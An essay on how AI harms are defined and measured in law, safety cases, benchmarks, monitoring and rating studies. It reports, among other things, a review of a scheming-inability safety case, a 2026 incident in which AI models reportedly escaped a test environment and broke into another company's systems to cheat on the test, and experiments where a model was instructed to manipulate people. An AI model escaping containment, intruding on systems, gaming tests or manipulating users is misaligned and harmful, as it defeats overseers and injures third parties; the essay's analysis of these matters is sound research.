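In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers had not intended. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by six outside reviewers, reports that the safety case did not define severe harm. The reviewers think the company has to state the scale of harm it means until society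 agrees on one. They used their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

The limit chosen for severe harm affects whether the safety case succeeds. One of its premises is that humans under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The outage refutes the premise if severe harm starts at $1 billion, but not if it starts near human extinction. Their other main example, a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital, cost about $460 million, which is below their own limit.

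### Three cases

The table applies the definitions to three hypothetical cases. In the first, a user dies by suicide after months of conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. In the second, the company behind an AI assistant unlawfully sells advertisers a rough guess at the income of each of its ten million users, most of whom would barely mind. In the third, a hiring tool that many employers use rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity.

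| Definition | Chatbot death | Small privacy loss for millions | Discriminatory hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (EU) | Yes, if an incident or malfunction led to it | Unclear | Yes, if on a large scale |
| AI incident (OECD) | Yes, if the chatbot's use led to it | Yes | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | No | No | No |
| Severe harm (Google DeepMind) | No | No | No |

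One death is enough to meet the European definition of a serious incident. The Commission's draft covers only high-risk systems, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes a separate article that requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents too. A developer could still dispute what caused the death, or argue that a chatbot trained to be agreeable did not malfunction when it agreed with the user.

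Under the state laws, more deaths would not necessarily change the answer. If the same chatbot contributed to 500 suicides in a year, they would presumably count as 500 separate incidents, each below the limit, and encouraging suicide is not among the three things the model must do. Google DeepMind's definition leaves out the death because Shah and colleagues exclude any harm that happens regularly, which also rules out discrimination and most breaches of privacy.

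The privacy case is the hardest to classify under the European definition. Data protection is a fundamental right and ten million people is a large scale, but the interference with each person may not be significant. The draft does not specify whether many small interferences add up to a significant one.

California's definition of property includes intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that stolen or sold data on 10 million people, worth $150 a person, is a $1.5 billion loss. But the loss would also have to come from one of the three listed kinds of conduct. It might count if a model stole the data without human oversight, but not if the company sold it.

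The hiring tool is one of the European Commission's examples of a breach that companies should report. A definition based on rights avoids one of the difficulties with baselines, because the tool violates an applicant's right not to suffer discrimination even if the employer would have hired someone else anyway. Requiring the breach to be large in scale brings back a different difficulty, because a breach by the same tool at one small firm might not have to be reported, even though each rejected applicant would be treated just as badly.

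Other laws cover some of the harms that the state definitions omit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state laws and proposals on AI concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in targeting catastrophes. The Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact.

### Treating harms as risks

All of these definitions except the OECD's belong to laws or plans for managing risk. In the 2023 law review article *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski calls this "a choice with consequences". Legislators could instead ban a practice, or rely on lawsuits by the people it injures. Kaminski argues that risk regulation comes with habits from the other fields that use it, such as environmental law.

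Regulators who think in terms of risk tend to assume that people will use a technology, so they try to fix it rather than ask whether anyone should use it. They are best at dealing with harms that are easy to count, and can overlook other harms and the people, often marginalised, who suffer them. They may also present a policy decision as a technical one. Risk regulation usually doesn't compensate injured people, whereas a lawsuit can compensate them and show a company what went wrong.

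The RAISE Act fits Kaminski's description quite well, because it measures catastrophe in casualties and dollars and gives injured people no right to sue over violations. The EU's AI Act fits less well, because it bans some uses outright, including most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, and protects rights even though nobody has settled whether rights can be quantified. Kaminski was describing tendencies, and the AI Act suggests that legislators can resist some of them.

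Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that what looks like an objective risk results from people's choices about what to name, measure and address, and that those choices shape which harms get priority. Their main example comes from 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get data that would help them cheat on the test. Press reports described a "rogue" agent. Domino and Weedon object that this drew attention away from the people who had designed and configured the exercise, although an independent investigation described several of their decisions. If the risk seems to lie in the model, managing it becomes the job of the companies and their technical experts, and questions about rights and accountability get less attention.

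The example shows what the coverage emphasised, but it doesn't show that different wording would have changed what anyone did. Legal definitions are better evidence for the argument because they determine what a company has to tell the government. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the AI Act, but future incidents may not be. In California, a break-in that hurt nobody and cost less than $1 billion would be reportable only if it met the law's conditions on deception.

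Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, also criticise most risk assessment methods for taking the viewpoint of the companies that build or use AI. They propose having affected users, community representatives and experts label real incidents, then ranking harms by those judgements. That would change who defines serious harm, though someone would still have to choose the labellers and the categories they use.

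### Clear definitions and narrow ones

The usual reply to such criticism is that a law needs a definition narrow enough to enforce. In her memorandum on the original RAISE bill, Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Similarly, the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case could not assess a claim about severe harm until they had defined the term.

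This is a good argument for clear definitions, but a clear definition doesn't have to be narrow. "One death" is as precise as "more than 50 deaths or serious injuries", and easier to apply than "significantly harm humanity". The need for precision therefore doesn't explain why California's threshold is 51 people rather than one.

The Commission argues, more convincingly, that a broader definition would send officials many reports that require no action. An agency with a small staff may well do more good by concentrating on a few grave incidents. But the number of reports an agency can handle depends on its budget, so a definition narrowed for this reason partly reflects what legislators were willing to spend.

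A narrow definition also does less damage when another law covers what it leaves out, as SB 243 partly does for chatbots and suicide. Small losses spread over millions of people seem most likely to be left out of all these laws, because no single victim has much reason to complain.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The definition of "catastrophic risk" is not among them, so its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion will stay the same unless legislators change them.

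## From a definition to a measurement

Officials applying California's limit of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries can start from records that hospitals and coroners already keep. No such records exist for humiliation or emotional dependence, so a researcher measuring either has to decide what to look for and how to recognise it, and different decisions produce different figures.

Social scientists have had this problem for decades with ideas such as democracy, ideology and media bias. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply social science methods to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Their scheme, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, has four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measurement instrument and the measurement.

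### Counting text that demeans people

Suppose researchers want to know how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The background concept is everything people might mean by this, for any group and any idea of what demeans it, so it is too broad to count.

The systematised concept is an explicit definition, tied to things that an observer could find in a text. The researchers first choose the groups, for example women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They might then define demeaning text as text that has dehumanising or offensive associations, or that threatens people's sense of security or dignity. This is still too vague for someone with a chatbot's reply in front of them, so the researchers search linguistics and social psychology for patterns that mark such text. Wallach and colleagues list five:

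- equating a group with an animal;
- calling for a group to be treated like animals;
- equating a group with an object;
- describing qualities of a group that resemble those of an object;
- equating a group with a disease or disorder.

Each of the five indicators is the number of times one pattern occurs in a reply. Adding the indicators gives the reply's score, and adding the scores of many replies gives a total.

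The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces these counts, and designing it is called operationalisation. If people are to do the counting, the researchers must decide which people. Sociolinguists are trained to spot such patterns, while members of the groups have experience that outsiders lack. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks, are probably cheapest but may need more training. Whoever does it needs written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and the researchers need pilot studies to find out where the guidelines are ambiguous. (What to do when careful annotators still disagree is a separate problem.)

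The measurement is the number annotators get when they apply the procedure to actual replies. Its meaning depends on where the replies came from. A total based on deliberately provocative prompts is weak evidence of what ordinary users see.

Adding up the counts treats every pattern as equally bad, even though it looks like the least controversial step. A reply that compares older workers to worn-out machines twice scores 2, while a reply that calls once for disabled people to be treated like animals scores 1. The researchers could give some patterns more weight, but they can't get the weights from linguistics.

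Wallach and colleagues want researchers to write down the definition separately from the procedure so that more people can dispute it. A disability campaigner or a legislator can object to a list of five patterns much more easily than to a choice that exists only in annotation software.

### Why researchers skip the definition

AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to a test. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of whether language models produce stereotypes. Both offer only a general definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers had to rely on their own definitions. They might disagree, for example, about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

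*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers skip defining a concept because it takes a lot of work. People may grasp the concept only by intuition, and listing every case can be impossible, so researchers are tempted to define it by whatever is easy to measure. Even careful definitions can leave their scope unsettled or exclude cases they should include. For instance, a scheme that classifies every slur as profanity cannot distinguish a hostile slur from one that the targeted group has reclaimed.

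Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could reduce the effort involved. They used an OpenAI model to write two specifications of hate-based rhetoric, which companies already claim to measure, and converted an existing human definition into the same format. An expert gave all three 1 out of 5 for clarity, but the AI versions scored somewhat better than the human one on connecting the concept to observable text. One expert's marks are weak evidence for ranking the methods, and the human definition may have lost something in the conversion.

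### Seven kinds of validity

An engineer can check a thermometer against the freezing point of water, but there is no agreed set of correct answers for checking a measurement of demeaning text. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend gathering several kinds of indirect evidence about validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. The table applies these kinds of evidence to the example.

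| Kind of validity | What to check | A failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the definition and procedure look reasonable | A colleague notices that the patterns omit common slurs |
| Content | Whether the definition covers the main aspects of the concept, and whether the procedure follows the definition | Disabled people point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational"; an auditor finds a bug that drops one pattern from the total |
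| Convergent | Whether the results resemble those of a trusted instrument for the same or a similar concept | Human annotators and software trained to find the same patterns give very different counts |
| Discriminant | Whether the results differ from measurements of something else | Rude replies that demean no group get high scores |
| Hypothesis | Whether the results confirm what researchers already know | Users often complain about demeaning text, but the scores show no relation to complaints |
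| Predictive | Whether the results predict something related outside the measurement | Prompts that mention a group often lead to demeaning replies, but the scores don't help to identify those prompts |
| Consequential | What the measuring and its results do to people | A company uses the scores to block text, and also blocks advice to members of these groups on writing about their own lives |

A measurement can pass one check and still fail another. Software trained to find the same five patterns would probably agree with the annotators but also miss "inspirational", so checking agreement alone would not reveal the omission.

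Consequential validity differs from other types of validity because even a perfectly accurate measurement could lack it. Someone who thinks validity is only about accuracy might call it a question about whether to use the measurement, but a regulator would have to answer that question either way.

Wallach and colleagues add that showing a measurement is valid in one setting does not establish that it is valid in another. They also say that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough, although high-stakes uses demand more. Even a valid count of demeaning text would not show whether anyone read the text or was hurt by it, because the count measures only the system's behaviour.

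### Tests before release

Most published figures on AI safety come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the results. A developer can give every model the same prompts, and can run a benchmark before any user is exposed to a danger. Because the test doesn't involve users, there are no injuries to observe.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and describes the usual result as a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Designers turn an abstract danger into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's replies to a score. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only score was a pass or fail rate, so a mildly bad reply could count as much as a disastrous one. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale.

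The prompts are also limited. Of the 210 benchmarks, 81% covered only dangers their designers already knew about, and 68% used single exchanges. A single-exchange test would miss a chatbot that answers each message acceptably but deepens a user's despair over several months. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative, but the percentages are high enough that modest coding errors would matter little.

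They conclude that scores do not translate directly into harm. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users' exposure to harm has not necessarily halved, because nobody has established how the scale relates to what happens to users.

One fix is to multiply a model's failure rate for each kind of request by how often people make that request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate or toxicity, so its failure rate was about twice as high on hate. Hate requests were also nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real conversations, which made the estimated number of failures per query about six times as high. The calculation assumes that real requests are about as hard to refuse as the test prompts, which may not be true.

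The amount of harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, 12.5% of replies from each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, fell below the "good" standard. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because Yu and colleagues put its share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. They stress that this burden is not a count of harmed teenagers. An AI model graded the replies, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of 30.

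Estimating an outcome in dollars takes even more assumptions. Yu and colleagues start from a copyright benchmark that GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the time and estimate a legal liability of roughly $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. They also need the share of users who try to trick the model, the chance that a rights holder sues, the number of queries and the typical damages, none of which come from the benchmark. The estimate covers only the company's liability, so it leaves out harm to an author whose work the model copies but who never sues.

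### Monitoring real use

Once a system is in use, its developer can examine real conversations and knows the total number. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week. About 0.51% of American conversations were about elections or voting, about 0.01% contained a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and about 0.002% contained a request that broke the company's election rules.

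As rates, these figures are more useful than a list of alarming examples. But 0.002% of 250,000 is only five conversations, and two or three more would have raised the rate by about half. The company also wrote the rules that define a violation. A monitoring system records that someone asked for a misleading leaflet, but it can't show whether the leaflet reached a voter, or what the same person did with another company's model.

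Companies also publish individual cases of misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) discusses a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026. One case concerned a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Such a case shows far more than a percentage does about how people misuse AI and how serious the misuse can be, but it doesn't show how many similar projects the company failed to notice.

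Allison-Hope and Wallace ask how companies could make their disclosures more consistent and comparable. Both have a professional interest in the answer. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published recommendations on disclosure, and Partnership on AI is a client of Allison-Hope. Consistency is still needed, because if one company reports cases and another reports rates, nobody can tell whose product people misuse more.

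### Incident reports and missing denominators

Of these sources, incident reports give the most direct evidence of harm, because they can start from a death, an injury or a loss. They are also the only one that can reveal a danger nobody thought to test for or monitor. But a count of reports is a seriously incomplete measure of how much harm AI does.

In an invented example, chatbot A has 100 million users and 40 reported injuries, while chatbot B has 5 million users and 10 reported injuries. A looks worse by number of reports, but B looks worse per million users, with 2 reports compared with 0.4 for A. If people report one in ten injuries from A but half of those from B, the true totals are 400 and 20, which is 4 injuries per million users for each chatbot.

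A regulator who has only the reports doesn't know how many people were exposed or how many injuries occurred. Even the number of users may be the wrong denominator if B's users spend ten times as long talking to it.

Reports of harm are probably not missing at random. A family may connect a suicide with a chatbot because the conversations are still on the person's phone, but an applicant rejected by a hiring tool because of their ethnicity may never learn that the employer used one. Legal definitions exclude other cases, as California's excludes most injuries to individuals.

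Companies also have reasons not to search hard for incidents, since a firm that does will find more of them and may then appear more dangerous than a careless rival. A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes safe harbours, meaning legal protection for firms that monitor their systems in good faith, disclose incidents and fix them quickly. This would probably produce better information, but reports could also jump in the first year even if injuries were falling.

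Nor do reports supply a baseline. For a trend, investigators would need a comparison group of people who did not use the system.

### Seven chatbots on voting rules

Before the November 2026 US midterms, several organisations tested what chatbots tell voters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the largest test, which the consultancy Dewey Digital ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven AI products, including chatbots and Google's AI search features.

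In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% stated an outdated or inaccurate fact. This happened in one in three of Claude's answers, one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, through which programmers connect Claude to their own software, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers. NPR reported all three responses in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026).

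The dispute is about what "Claude" refers to. The chatbot on the website combines a model with the company's instructions, search tools and filters. A programmer who uses the developer interface may get the model without some of these. If the difference matters, the one-in-three figure partly describes something that most voters never use, though it may still describe other companies' products built on the same model. If the nonprofit is right, the difference hardly matters here. Asking the same questions through both channels on the same days, and publishing both error rates, would do much to settle the dispute.

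Microsoft's response raises a timing problem, because a figure that was correct in October may be wrong by election day. Yu and colleagues advise testers to record the interface, the date of access and the exact system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Testers often cannot see a company's own system prompt, so this advice only partly solves the problem.

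The result also depends on which failures a study counts. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% of the October answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. More than twice as many contained an error. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study that classed nearly a third of voting answers as "incomplete or outdated", a category that includes answers that are true but leave something out.

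The States United Democracy Center ran another test and got technically accurate answers that often failed to direct voters to official sources. Its researcher Michael Pomante argued that accuracy "isn't the only measure that matters". In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish-language voting questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A count of false statements would not show this gap, although a voter who gets no answer may be no better prepared than one who gets a bad answer.

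The choice of sample also affects the measured error rate. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, collected 2,400 responses about ten states. It chose the states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. This is a sensible way to find outdated answers, but it would probably overstate the error rate for the whole country.

None of these figures measures how many people lost their vote. Combining Claude's error rate with Anthropic's figure of 0.51% for conversations about elections wouldn't give an estimate either, because those conversations include questions about candidates and campaigns, and nobody knows how many users acted on a wrong answer without checking it.

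Some of those users would otherwise have relied on a worse source. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes this point about chatbots and political information generally, and describes an experiment in which older models improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did. The experiment covered issues such as climate change and immigration, so it doesn't justify giving users a wrong registration deadline, but it does show why an error rate doesn't measure net harm.

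### A common system for tracking harm

Better coordination could remove some of these problems. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) proposes a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Esmer, of the Wharton School, and Ozel, of the University of Texas, proposed it in November 2026, while politicians in Washington were debating whether to slow AI development.

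Standard rules could require every company to use the same definition of an incident, state which version of its system was involved, and publish the number of users or conversations alongside the number of incidents. Regulators could then compare companies and track changes over time. Independent verification would make it harder for a company to omit bad results or grade its own system generously. In the voting dispute, a verifier with access to both versions of Claude could have compared them directly.

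Neither measure would uncover an injury that the victim never noticed, or show that the AI system caused an injury. A verifier can confirm that a company followed the counting rules, but a poor rule applied consistently still gives a poor measurement. If the standard definition of demeaning text omitted "inspirational", every company's figures would omit it, even if they agreed closely with one another. Standards are also hard to change once years of data depend on them.

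Even independent verifiers may check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Whether a system avoids these failures would depend largely on who pays the verifiers and who is allowed to change the list of harms they check.

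## How context and judgement change what counts as harmful

Even if every AI company reported harmful replies under one standard definition, two reviewers could still classify the same reply differently. People often treat the two possible reasons for this as one when they call harm "context-dependent".

Reviewers may disagree about whether a chatbot's response is harmful because they imagine different users. A recommendation to fast for two days may do nothing to a healthy adult but put someone with diabetes in hospital. The reviewers would probably agree about each case if they saw what happened. They may also disagree because they judge the same effects differently. Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about a religion, and a believer who reads it feels insulted for an afternoon. The reviewers can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the joke harmed the believer.

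Questions of context and questions of judgement call for different evidence. A clinical trial can show what fasting does to people with diabetes better than a survey of opinions can, but it can't establish whether an insult that upsets someone for an afternoon counts as a harm.

### The same advice for different users

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked three leading models questions about health and money. They also asked professionals in healthcare and finance to invent clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might have heavy debts, a chronic illness and nobody to help them. An AI judge then scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then for a particular client.

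The answers scored about 5 for a generic user and 5 to 6 for clients with low vulnerability. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe".

Users could try to close this gap by describing themselves. In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, which was still about a point below the score for a generic user.

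The researchers did not check the judge against human experts, and a judge that reads about a client's troubles may score more harshly. The pattern held for all three models and both subjects, but the same judge scored everything, so this consistency doesn't rule out bias. The direction of the effect is still easy to believe, but its size is much less certain.

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute extends the argument from individual users to their surroundings. After Hurricane Katrina, attention to the broken levee led to a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay argues that AI harms similarly arise from models interacting with people and organisations, so making one component safer may not reduce injuries. That is a good reason not to rely on tests of a model alone,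 but it counts less strongly against making the model safer, since a levee that held would presumably have saved many lives.

### Manipulation that fails and manipulation that works

Google DeepMind ran one of the larger experiments on how effects vary, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by inventing a deadline or exaggerating a danger, whereas rational persuasion relies on facts and sound reasons.

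They distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which disrespects a person's capacity to decide even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests.

On the counterfactual account of harm, a failed attempt seems to harm nobody, because its target ends up no worse off. Similarly, the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues count attempts as well, partly because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release but not its effects on the public.

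Nine experiments on public policy, investment or health involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether they supported police use of live facial recognition, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred.

About a third of the participants then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. For half of these, the model was instructed to use manipulative techniques. For the rest, it had the same goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

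Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could also commit part of a bonus payment by donating it to a campaign, staking it on their investment plan or exchanging it for a trial of the supplement. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. The rows on switching sides include only people who initially leaned against the side the cards or the model favoured.

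| Subject | Result | Cards | AI with a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Committed money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment | Committed money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Committed money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Compared with the cards, the model changed the most minds on investment and the fewest on health. On health, only the version instructed to manipulate made significantly more people switch sides than the cards did. The differences in money were significant only for investment.

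The baseline explains part of this pattern. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and changed more minds than the cards on the other subjects, so the model was compared against a higher baseline on health. A larger share of people switched sides after talking to the manipulative model about health (55%) than about public policy (49%).

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. On health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen an opinion they already held, but more likely to act on their opinions. Because these comparisons pool people who read cards with people who talked to the AI, they show that the populations respond differently to one-sided material, but not that the AI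 had a larger effect, relative to the cards, in one country than in another.

To measure process harm, an AI judge searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false promises. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they only gave a goal. Yet the shares of people who switched sides (49% and 46%) or signed a petition (about 40% and 39%) did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

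Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with less change of opinion, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. These correlations don't show cause, and the model may have appealed to fear with people who were already resisting. In conversations about investment and health, instructing the model to manipulate people did increase some changes of opinion. But the researchers had tested the judge only on policy conversations and did not count techniques in the others, so it is unknown whether more frequent use of the techniques caused the increase.

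A regulator who used the number of manipulative replies to predict how many people would change their minds would often be wrong. A change of mind is also an imperfect measure of outcome harm. Someone who moves their savings from a risky fund to a safe one may be better off, and rational persuasion probably accounts for some of the changes. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they measured influence instead.

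Even the count of techniques depends on judgement. The AI judge was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of harder ones. If a regulator cares about manipulation for its own sake, the 30.3% figure matters however few people changed their minds, and more experiments would not settle whether regulators should care about this.

### How far people disagree

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) studied disagreement about harm directly in *PLURIHARMS*. They had a language model rewrite thousands of chatbot requests at 11 levels, from harmless to clearly harmful, and selected 150, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred people in the United States each rated all 150 for harm on a scale from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle given as an example of a 0.

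Raters disagreed more about requests at middle-to-high levels of harm, roughly 0.4 to 0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. One such request was for the objects that academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. The person asking might be a student writing an essay or someone at risk of self-harm.

Features of the request, such as whether it involved children or crime, explained about 27% of the variance in the ratings (how widely they spread around their average). The raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones.

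The 2% is a share of all the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues point out that most of this variation is between requests, which limits how much raters' traits could explain. Traits might account for a larger share of the disagreement about any single request, so the 2% doesn't show that it hardly matters who does the rating.

The figure also reflects only a general tendency to rate high or low. Suppose one rater gives 80 to a request about drugs and 20 to a request about guns, and another rater does the reverse. Both average 50, which leaves no difference in their averages for their traits to explain, even though they are 60 points apart on each request. When Li and colleagues looked for traits that mattered more for some kinds of request than others, they found small but significant effects.

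The unexplained variation includes the effects of mistakes, boredom and features of the requests that nobody coded, so the figures don't show that all of it reflects differences in values.

A prediction test gives better evidence that individuals differ consistently. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of one person's ratings, it predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. When it was given the group's average ratings instead, the error was about 25 points. If disagreement were only noise, a person's own ratings should not have helped. Some of the improvement may come from information about how each person uses the scale, such as never rating above 60.

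All the raters lived in the United States, and they judged requests rather than a chatbot's replies. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched for sets of safety ratings from several countries. Only eight of the 1,062 candidates recorded both the raters' demographics and where they came from. In six of those eight, raters' cultural background helped predict their ratings even after the analysis accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

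Saakyan and colleagues then sorted countries into four broad groups by their values. In most of the collections they could test, about 10% of items looked unsafe to exactly one group. For example, none of the eight raters from the more secular countries objected to an angry comment about the Catholic Church, but all five from a more traditional group did. A company that recruited raters only from the more secular group would have recorded the comment as safe.

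The 10% is a rough estimate, since a group needed only three raters to count, and it falls to about 3% under a stricter test. The groups also combine very different countries.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images from a set of 1,000, made from prompts likely to cause problems. Each rater scored, from 0 to 4, how harmful they found an image and how harmful they thought others would find it. Men's scores averaged 0.77 for themselves and 1.13 for others, while women's averaged 0.98 and 1.21.

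Every group rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves, but the gap varied. It was 0.34 for White raters and 0.14 for Black raters, mostly because Black raters found the images more harmful to themselves than White raters did. Women had a smaller gap than men, and it barely changed after the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, so it was not just a reaction to pictures of women.

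The question about others asked raters to predict how harmful other people would find the images, so their predictions can be compared with the other raters' own answers. On average, raters found the images less harmful than they expected others to. They may have overestimated how easily people are upset, or they may have been thinking of people outside the panel. Some comments support the second explanation, since raters worried about survivors of the September 11 attacks and women who had been harassed at work.

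A rater who reasons like this is estimating an effect on somebody else, while another rater may be reporting their own disgust. If the form asks only "Is this harmful?", nobody can tell which of the two a rater is doing.

### Mistakes, unclear instructions and values

Raters can also disagree because some misunderstood the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) examined 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated. For each rater, they built a simple model of which features led that person to call a conversation unsafe, and compared it with a model built from experts' ratings.

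Some raters called a conversation unsafe because the user had said something offensive, although the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Clearer training could fix this mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting an offensive user. The experts called those replies safe, but the instructions did not specify whether changing the subject was enough.

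The remaining disagreements look more like differences in values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) makes similar distinctions and warns that managers who don't know the cause of a problem may choose the wrong remedy. They might retrain raters when the instructions are at fault, or rewrite the instructions when the raters have different values. In practice the categories overlap, because writing instructions also involves value judgements. For example, to say whether changing the subject is enough, the writer has to decide how firmly a chatbot should challenge people.

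Small panels make it even harder to tell why raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study in which three people rated each post for hateful and offensive content, acknowledges that a 2–1 split may mean that the raters disagree about what counts as hateful or offensive, or that one of them misread the post.

### Three verdicts on one joke

After people rate an output, someone has to combine their ratings. Suppose a chatbot writes a joke about wheelchair users, and ten people rate its harmfulness from 0 to 100. The company shows anything that scores below 30, adds a warning from 30 to 59, and blocks anything at 60 or above. The seven raters who don't use a wheelchair each give the joke 10, and the three who do each give it 90.

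| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7 of 10 ratings are below 30 | Show it |
| Average | (7 × 10 + 3 × 90) ÷ 10 = 34 | Add a warning |
| Most-affected group's average | (3 × 90) ÷ 3 = 90 | Block it |

The warning matches nobody's opinion, because no rater gave a score anywhere near 34. A single rating could also change the result. If one of the wheelchair users had misread the joke and would otherwise have given it 10, correcting that score would lower the overall average to 26 and remove the warning.

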